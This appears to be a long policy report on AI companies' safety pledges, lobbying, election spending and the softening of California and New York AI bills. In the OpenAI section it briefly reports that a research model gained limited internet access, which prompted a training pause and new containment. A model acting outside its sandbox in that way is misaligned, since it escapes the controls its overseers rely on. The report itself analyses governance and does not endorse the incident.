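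One reviewer complained of safety-washing, saying companies were "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences on the largest risks were marginal. The panel found almost no truly independent review of companies' safety tests, partly because some developers pay their outside testers. At OpenAI, outside testers finished only after staff were already using the model widely.

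The institute isn't neutral. It organised the 2023 pause letter, and one of the seven reviewers founded Encode, a co-sponsor of SB 53. On two of the indicators, companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The institute also concedes that it has to take companies' official reports as truthful. These are reasonable grounds for discounting a company's exact score, but the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause is harder to dismiss, since anyone can compare the old documents with the new ones.

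King and Lenox had suggested that the press and campaign groups might discipline an industry that won't discipline itself. This happened to some extent when Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the retreat to far more people than read safety frameworks. But bad publicity is a weak penalty if every leading competitor gets it too.

### How Anthropic's framework changed

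Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

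Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that promise. Anthropic had made four smaller revisions by July. The table compares the older promises with version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It also draws on the summary of the changes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre for AI governance.

| Promise | What happened | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
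| Guard against help with known chemical and biological weapons | Kept; Anthropic says it will maintain or improve the safeguards | It expects to manage this whatever other companies do |
| Pause if safeguards fall behind | Dropped | If careful developers stop alone, careless ones set the pace |
| Secure advanced models against well-resourced attackers | Loosened into a recommendation for the whole industry | It can't commit to such measures unilaterally |
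| Publish an assessment of overall risk | Added, with a plan for independent review | More transparency and accountability |
| Publish a roadmap of safety goals | Added, but as goals and not "hard commitments" | Ambitious but achievable goals push the company to make progress |

Anthropic still has a high tier in the new policy, for models that could replace all of its own researchers at a competitive cost, or that "dramatically" accelerate AI progress, which means doubling its pace. If computing power and better methods together normally improve AI by a factor of 9 in a year, the threshold would be a factor of around 81. Anthropic would also have to find it plausible that automated research was substantially responsible for the acceleration. Anthropic makes substantial promises for this tier, but it decides when they begin to apply. It would log and analyse all its critical development work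 and have at least one disinterested outsider review its risk report.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. The person who led the policy's rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. But the same person concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that."

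The concession matters more than the dispute over the word "broke". For more than two years, Anthropic benefited from a promise that its audience thought was firmer than it was. That is close to safety-washing, even if nobody meant to mislead. In the company's favour, it announced the change openly and explained it, and according to GovAI, it didn't lower any safeguard already in place.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". This reason has force, because if one company stops and four don't, the world still gets the dangerous model, perhaps from the least careful of the four. But Anthropic also acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so the company gave up the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

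A collective-action problem is also a standard argument for law, since a law can bind all competitors at once. Anthropic agrees, and writes that it would probably be best for third parties to judge every frontier developer's safety case. So a company that drops a promise because of a collective-action problem should be pressing hard for a binding version of it. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is consistent with this, but the leaked federal draft that Hashim called weak is evidence that the company isn't pressing hard.

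By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all expressed support for some kind of coordinated slowdown. The Future of Life Institute points out that each offer depends on many companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms they can verify. No company has said what would trigger the pause or who would decide. Under these conditions, a company that supports a pause doesn't have to do anything until governments have made most of the arrangements.

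### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI made its most specific promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024 and said it would integrate the work across its research groups. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI had published neither a total nor a yearly schedule, so outsiders had no figures to check the promise against.

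OpenAI published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Under the first version, OpenAI rated models' risk from low to critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower, and would stop developing a model if that risk was critical.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying that it would handle that risk through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic adopted the same reasoning ten months later. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. These conditions limit the exception, but OpenAI judges whether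 it has met them. The company's leaders can also overrule the internal Safety Advisory Group that applies the framework, a power that the Future of Life Institute urged the company to remove.

Other promises became stricter after things went wrong. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This was about two months after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. It says it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. It also requires a written, evidence-based safety case, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

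The review before staff use addresses a weakness that the index criticised in July, although the two incidents are more likely to have prompted it than the C grade. These measures are also easier to test than the 20% pledge was, because an auditor with access could time the 35 seconds. The pause is evidence against the most cynical view of AI companies, because OpenAI stopped its most valuable work for 11 days without waiting for competitors. But pausing after an escape is a much smaller commitment than promising not to build a model until its safeguards are ready.

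### Whether frameworks delay laws or help to write them

Some critics think policymakers should give company frameworks much less attention. A framework lasts only as long as a company's leaders want it to, and those leaders answer to investors who have spent billions of dollars on computing power and expect products in return. A legislator who sees a long document full of thresholds and tests may conclude that the companies have the problem under control. If the legislator does write a law, the companies' document becomes the first draft, and legislators may never consider measures the companies left out. Policy experts whom Wei interviewed in 2024 shared this last concern.

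The critics predicted that companies would discard their frameworks once they became inconvenient. This is roughly what has happened to the promises to pause, though many ordinary safeguards have stayed. There is less evidence for the critics' other claim, that frameworks reassure legislators. The experiments on environmental programmes show that this effect is possible, but nobody has run equivalent experiments on AI frameworks.

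The main counterargument is that companies' voluntary frameworks gave legislators a basis for writing laws. Before 2023, hardly anyone had written down which AI capabilities would be dangerous, how to test for them, or what to do if a test found them. Companies tried out answers at their own expense, and a rule based on existing practice is easier to defend against the charge that nobody can comply with it. GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, and the companies' promises didn't prevent these laws from passing.

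Voluntary commitments may still have delayed or weakened the laws. The simple model of self-regulation allows only a law or no law, but real companies can offer enough to turn a strict bill into a mild one. Nobody can observe what California would have passed if the companies had published nothing, so this part of the dispute will probably remain unresolved.

Law also influences voluntary frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. This fits the argument by Maxwell and colleagues that voluntary effort grows with the threat of regulation. It also suggests that people who value the frameworks should want the legal pressure to continue.

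Legislators mostly copied the format of companies' voluntary frameworks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of its contents. Anthropic covers its duties under that law in a separate compliance document, so it can revise its Responsible Scaling Policy without necessarily changing anything that California can enforce. Anthropic's promise to stop building a model that it couldn't make safe would have been the hardest to keep, and no state has made it binding.

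## Lobbying and election spending by AI companies

AI companies now spend record sums to influence the legislators who decide whether companies' promises become legal duties. US disclosure law makes part of this spending public, so it's fairly easy to find out who paid and how much. The effects of the spending are much harder to determine.

### Lobbying in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying from July to September 2026, the latest quarter reported. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, a review of the filings by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that this was 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the July to September quarter,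 the most of any large technology company (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

The company figures below come from Gold and three other reports. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) covers January to March. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* cites half-year figures from the Financial Times, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* cites Bloomberg's totals for 2025.

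| Company | Latest figure | Compared with earlier spending |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million, July–September 2026 | Below its 2025 average of $6.6 million a quarter |
| Amazon | $4.4 million, January–March 2026 | Close to its 2025 average |
| Google | About $6.5 million, January–June 2026 | Half of its 2025 total of $13.1 million |
| Microsoft | About $5 million, January–June 2026 | Slightly over half of its 2025 total of $9.4 million |
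| Anthropic | $3.53 million, January–June 2026 | Nearly three times the first half of 2025 |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million, January–June 2026 | Nearly twice the first half of 2025 |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million, all of 2025 | Seven times its 2024 total |

The older technology giants are spending on lobbying at about the same pace as in 2025, while AI developers' spending is growing fast from a low base. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Meta still spent more in one quarter than Anthropic and OpenAI together spent in half a year.

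AI companies can increase their lobbying for reasons other than opposing regulation. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, so companies have more to respond to. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the government may use its models. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the subjects of Anthropic's lobbying.

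Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". This is an exaggeration, since Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and outspent OpenAI in the first half of 2026. But endorsing one law doesn't show what a company will lobby for in the next, and Anthropic's leaked federal draft was milder than the FRONTIER Act.

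### What the filings don't show

Federal filings don't show which side a company took or divide the money by subject. Meta's $5.9 million covers everything it lobbied on, and nobody outside the company can tell how much went on AI. The problem is worse for companies that sell many other things. Truthout describes defence contractors such as Honeywell adding AI to their existing lobbying on military programmes.

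More than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, according to a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen reported in *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026). Because filings don't record hours, the count doesn't distinguish lobbyists who worked only on AI from those who raised it in one meeting.

It's also easy to count the same money twice. If a company spends $2 million on lobbying, including $500,000 on an outside firm, the company should report $2 million and the firm reports $500,000. Adding the two overstates the spending by $500,000. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* avoids this by taking only the larger figure for each organisation and year. By that method, federal lobbying totalled $5.33 billion in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent $7.5 million in one quarter last summer, and a full year at that rate would be about 0.6% of the 2025 total.

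Companies also fund lobbying through dues to trade associations, which report it under their own names. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) therefore counts trade associations along with 11 technology and AI companies, and puts their combined lobbying spending at $20 million for the first quarter of 2026. Federal reports also leave out state lobbying, which matters a lot because California and New York passed the first American laws on frontier AI safety.

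### Evidence given to regulators

A US agency considering a regulation usually publishes a notice and invites anyone to send written comments, which together form a docket. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has warned of "information capture", in which well-funded participants gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in AI policy.

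They worked in four steps:

1. They found 40 dockets from ten federal agencies that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance.
2. They collected 13,698 comments and removed duplicates, form letters and anything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664.
3. They used a language model to extract the citations, then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites.
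4. They compared types of commenter, adjusting for the length of each comment.

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table shows how many citations other commenters made for each citation by a business.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
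| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

(Three of these differences could be chance: universities and government bodies on legal sources, and trade associations on research.)

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. Companies did not appear to be overwhelming regulators with technical evidence, since business comments contained less of it than those of every other kind of organisation and cited mostly websites. Businesses also weren't unusual in citing their own work. Of the 38 commenters who accounted for 55% of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

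The word "alone" matters because companies can also lobby, testify and talk to journalists. The study also measures what commenters supplied, not what regulators did with it. Many of the dockets never led to a regulation, so there was often no outcome to measure. Tran and colleagues cite research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

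The comparison may understate what industry supplied. "Business" includes every kind of company that commented, so a few frontier developers could behave differently without changing the average much. The study also left out reports that commenters attached to their submissions. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies may leave the legal argument to their associations.

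The industry often asks regulators to wait for better evidence, as the dispute over "evidence-based" policy showed. But Tran and colleagues point out that when regulators asked for evidence, businesses provided less of it than the other organisations did.

Congressional hearings are less open than dockets because committees choose the witnesses. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach argues that they told stories about what AI is and where it is heading, then used those stories to make some forms of regulation seem natural and others infeasible or even anti-American.

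This is close to the agenda-setting that policy experts worried about in 2024, and the study uses a public record that anyone can check. But a witness's connection to the industry doesn't determine what they will ask for. At the first hearing, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency, which would be stronger regulation than any Congress has since passed. At the last hearing, former insiders criticised the companies. A thematic reading can identify which ideas dominated the hearings, but it can't show that senators adopted them because of the witnesses.

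### How election money affects lawmakers

Advertisements can help elect a friendly candidate, but election money also affects politicians it isn't spent on. Suppose 200 members of Congress would vote for a strict AI bill, and a super PAC can afford to attack ten of them. Each member thinks an attack would lower their chance of re-election by 10 percentage points. If all 200 are equally likely targets, each would expect supporting the bill to lower their chance by half a point on average.

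A member who cares a lot about AI will accept that risk, but one who has barely thought about the subject might not. If 30 such members quietly drop their support, the super PAC has changed 30 votes without buying an advertisement, and nothing would appear in its filings. The risk is much greater for the bill's author, who is the obvious person to attack, so the threat may also lead members to write fewer bills.

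Leading the Future, the largest AI political spending network, set out to repeat the success of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, NOTUS reported. Fairshake took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, and Brian Armstrong of the crypto exchange Coinbase boasted that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), by the writer who runs the spending tracker Tech Influence Watch, attributes much of these groups' leverage in Congress to lawmakers' fear of them.

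The deterrent effect is plausible but very hard to measure. A legislator who drops a bill out of fear has good reason to give a different explanation, and some legislators drop bills because they have changed their minds. The best evidence would come from comparing similar legislators before and after a credible threat, but nobody seems to have done this for AI.

Donors might consider the spending worthwhile. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act and later became Leading the Future's main target, told NOTUS that $100 million was "just a [venture capital] investment" for the industry. If $100 million raises the chance of a favourable law by one percentage point, donors break even when the law is worth $10 billion to them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, so $10 billion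 is about 1% of either company. But the donors own only part of these companies, so they would share the gains with investors who gave nothing.

Campaign Legal Center, which wants to end unlimited election spending, counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark money groups before the 2026 elections. It describes this as an operation to drown out the public. The total indicates the scale of the spending, but it includes gifts from donors who were trying to defeat each other's candidates.

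### Leading the Future, Meta and Public First

The super PAC network Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in funding and pledges. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state AI laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the biggest donors. The network has an arm for each party, with Think Big supporting Democrats and American Mission supporting Republicans.

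Published fundraising totals for Leading the Future vary because some include its affiliates. In April 2026, the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). In June, the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that Leading the Future had raised more than $75 million and spent $23.5 million.

Meta set up its own political committees. In 2025 it created the American Technology Excellence Project and a California committee called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, whose initials spell "META". In February 2026 the New York Times reported two more, one for each party, and an initial budget of $65 million for all four. They support state candidates who are friendly to the AI industry. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported that both sides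 of the AI debate are spending on state elections. Totals for congressional races don't include this money. For a company that wants to avoid laws like SB 53, state races may be a better place to spend than congressional ones.

Public First is the main opposing network. It wants stronger safeguards, backs candidates from both parties, and pledged $50 million for 2026. Anthropic's $20 million went to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave another $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

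The safety side is less transparent about its donors than the pro-AI side. Leading the Future, as a super PAC, must name its donors. Public First Action doesn't have to, and it passed nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC in a single reporting period, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Its largest known donor, Anthropic, disclosed its gift voluntarily.

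Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an analysis of federal records in Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, published by The Intercept. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). If the allegation is right, voters could see who funded the network but not who finally received a large share of its money.

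In the Illinois primaries, AI and crypto groups ran television ads and sent fliers that only occasionally mentioned their industries, so voters often couldn't tell that AI was the issue. Fortune (2026) reported that the ads and fliers focused on opposing President Trump and supporting liberal policies. A win for such a campaign is therefore very weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation.

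### The fight over Alex Bores

The most expensive contest between the networks was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He finished second to Micah Lasher. The Intercept counted slightly less spending on the race, $21.3 million, which is 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

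Public First's critics treated this as a plain defeat. In a news story that Encode reposted, Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, dismissed attempts to find good news in it by saying, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." Public First had outspent its opponent by nearly two to one, so a shortage of money can't explain the result.

But Leading the Future didn't get a supporter of its position either, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Its spending may still deter other legislators from writing a bill like the RAISE Act. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which could weaken that deterrent, though he had lost and may have been looking for a consolation.

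Both networks had excellent records in the other primaries. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won, one had lost, and two had not yet faced voters. Public First Action had won every race it entered except the one for Bores, according to an article reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The most likely explanation for two opposing groups both winning so often is that they mostly chose candidates who were going to win anyway.

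### The November results

White's tracker deals with this problem by sorting races before counting wins. *Election results* classifies a general election race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or leaning towards one party. In races with a clearer favourite, the tracker separates money that helped the favourite from money that helped the underdog, and marks races with substantial money on both sides as mixed.

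Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent supported losing candidates. Small gifts to candidates who are sure to win raise the success rate and may buy some gratitude, but they aren't evidence that the money changed any result.

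AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, less than half of the roughly $170 million that crypto groups spent, so the two need separate totals. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), published the morning after the vote, reports that the combined groups had lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by then. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides, but $64 million of that came from crypto groups in one Ohio race, where Brown won a Senate seat again.

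AI groups had spent money in nine of those 12 races. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that ran a pro-AI advertisement in Kansas. Guardrails Alliance is a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules.

| Race | AI money | Result for the group |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's network: nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost |
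| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (Republican) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future and any other AI groups: $81,000 for Roger Marshall (Republican) | Lost |
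| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in her primary | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against Buckhout | Won |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Won |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican), in his primary | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican), in his primary | Won |

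Stan puts the South Carolina spending higher, at $4.8 million. By either figure, it was the most the AI industry spent on a competitive general election race.

Party explains almost all of the difference between the groups that want stronger rules, which won three of four races, and the groups opposing them, which won none of six. Democrats won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, and the Republican lost every race in the table except Nebraska. Public First also lost in Alabama, where it had supported a Republican.

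AI money was a small part of these contests. According to The Intercept's analysis, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. It would probably have spent that money if it mainly wanted to change who sat in Congress, but it might have held the money back if it cared more about earning gratitude and a good success rate, or about keeping a reserve to threaten people with.

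Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Altman had already said in October, before the vote, that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He had no obvious reason to belittle the effort, since Brockman is his colleague, so his remark is more credible than a victory claim from either network.

There is some evidence that AI itself hurt the candidates whom the industry supported. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent Graham "Data Center Darline", and on the same night voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But people mostly oppose data centres because of their effects on the local area, and a voter or politician who opposes them could have no interest in audits of frontier models.

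If deterrence depends on fear, the losses should have made legislators bolder. Within about a month, members of Congress had put forward the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, which is consistent with that prediction. But the Hugging Face hack and the coming change of party control could also explain these bills, and a serious bill usually takes longer than four weeks to write, so work on them may have begun before the losses.

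### When a favourable decision follows a donation

Campaign Legal Center says the AI industry's spending on Trump's new administration had produced clear "returns" in influence over policy before the industry turned to Congress. In September 2026 The Lever, an investigative news outlet, linked donations to the end of a federal AI reporting rule. Such a sequence shows that donors had a reason to give and that officials later did something the donors may have liked. That justifies asking for emails and meeting records, but it can't establish that officials would have decided differently without the money.

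President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training plans and the results of their safety tests. The Republican platform promised in July 2024 to repeal it. AI companies and executives gave to Trump's inaugural committee after he won the election that November, and he revoked the order on his first day in office. Although the revocation came soon after the gifts, they can't have caused the promise to repeal the order, which was made months earlier.

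The donations may still have made the administration less likely to bring back a similar requirement, or given donors a say in what replaced it. Companies also give to presidents for reasons unrelated to any one rule, such as government contracts, tariffs or fear of being the only competitor that didn't give.

Three kinds of evidence would make the case for a link between a donation and a decision much stronger. The first is a dated request from a donor for the specific change, made before officials had committed to it. The second is evidence that officials treated companies that gave differently from similar companies that didn't. The third, and most direct, is a draft showing that officials planned to keep a rule and removed it after hearing from a donor. Drafts often survive when a legislature writes the rule, because each version of a bill is public.

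## How AI bills were softened between draft and law

Because the versions of a bill are public, and companies' letters about it often are too, anyone can test a claim of industry influence in three steps:

1. Compare two versions of the bill and list the changes.
2. Match each change to a written demand with an earlier date.
3. Ask who else wanted the same change.

People who allege that lobbying changed a bill tend not to rule out other explanations. A governor may have threatened a veto, or the clause may have had an obvious flaw. An amendment that matches an unusual detail of a group's request, such as a particular number of days, is better evidence of influence than one that only adds the "flexibility" many people ask for.

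### SB 1047 and Anthropic's letter

SB 1047 covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill required developers to set up safety governance before training a model, and to assess its risks, subject to an outside audit, before using or releasing it. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would oversee this. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have to identify their customers and be able to shut down those customers' work. The bill also protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The state could sue a developer for large penalties even if no harm had happened yet.

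On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only with amendments. It wanted deterrence to replace most enforcement before harm occurred. Each developer would write and publish its own safety plan, and the state wouldn't prescribe the contents. If a catastrophe happened, the quality of the plan would count in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Part of Anthropic's argument was that safety science is too young for detailed rules.

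Deterrence works badly for very large harms. Suppose a company worth $20 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $200 million. It has no financial reason to spend $500 million on a safeguard that would remove the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $2 billion in expected harm. Penalizing the company before any harm occurs can close this gap if the regulator knows which safeguard to require, but Anthropic doubted that any regulator did.

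The committee amended the bill in August, removing the Frontier Model Division and adding a link between safety plans and liability. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill".

Pressure to amend the bill came from others besides Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz had objected to it on 2 August. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter to the Assembly's speaker objecting that even the amended bill had "substantial problems". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom for a veto and cited criticism by two Democratic members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna. But Anthropic's letter proposed specific replacements, so it is a likely source for some of the new terms.

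OpenAI's opposition is harder to link to changes in the text because it objected to the bill as a whole. In a letter of 21 August, the company argued that frontier AI safety was a matter for the federal government and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that OpenAI hadn't criticised a single provision.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller ones caused harm. This was an argument for a broader law, but he signed a narrower one a year later, so his stated reason was a poor predictor of what he would accept.

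### What SB 53 kept and lost

Whether SB 53 became weaker depends on which earlier version the final law is compared with. The Senate voted 37 to 0 for a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute. By July 2025, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed it, Wiener had added duties for developers of frontier models. The bill was then narrowed before Newsom signed it. For example, the July version would have required independent audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't.

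The table compares Anthropic's 2024 requests with both California bills.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, mainly penalise dishonesty and failure to publish or follow a plan | Partly: the attorney general could still seek a court order early | Yes |
| After a catastrophe, let the plan's quality count towards liability | Yes | No such clause |
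| No Frontier Model Division | Yes, though another agency took over some of its powers | Yes |
| No customer checks by cloud companies | No | Yes |
| 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | No | Yes, but 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection for direct employees only | No | Yes, and only for some of them |

SB 53 is closer to the letter than the amended SB 1047 was, except on liability. Wiener's staff could have taken the 15-day reporting deadline from the letter or from the EU's AI Act, which also gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report most serious incidents.

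The governor's influence is an even better alternative explanation. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. A legislator whose bill was just vetoed has good reason to base the next one on what the governor's advisers recommend. Companies also lobbied the governor, so they may still have influenced the outcome, but there are fewer public records of that lobbying.

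Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 became weaker after technology companies lobbied, and that safety and liability provisions were traded away. Injured people can still sue under ordinary negligence law, but they can't rely on the act to define what a careful developer would have done.

In August 2024, Anthropic listed incentives to make safety plans effective, such as stronger liability, among three "essential" elements of any frontier AI law. It warned that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, which has fines of up to $1 million, including for developers that break their own safety plans, but no penalty for writing a weak plan. The law was incomplete by Anthropic's 2024 standard, though endorsing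 it may have been a sensible compromise after a veto.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the whistleblower terms also narrowed late in the process. The new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the advertising team who finds a buried test result would have to rely on California's general law for people who report illegal conduct.

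### New York's RAISE Act

New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it afterwards, a practice called chapter amendment. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes it as an alternative to a veto. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to City & State (2025), Hochul opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to SB 53, and legislators then won back some of their terms.

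| Term | As passed, June 2025 | As signed, with the agreed amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that use enough computing power | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Safety plan | Due before release | Still due, but not before release |
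| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

"Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes such as a biological weapon. The ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm was the only term in the table that could have kept a product off the market.

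For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine fell from about 26 hours of revenue to under three. Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat $1 million fine, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), so the higher fine for repeat violations was probably a term that legislators saved.

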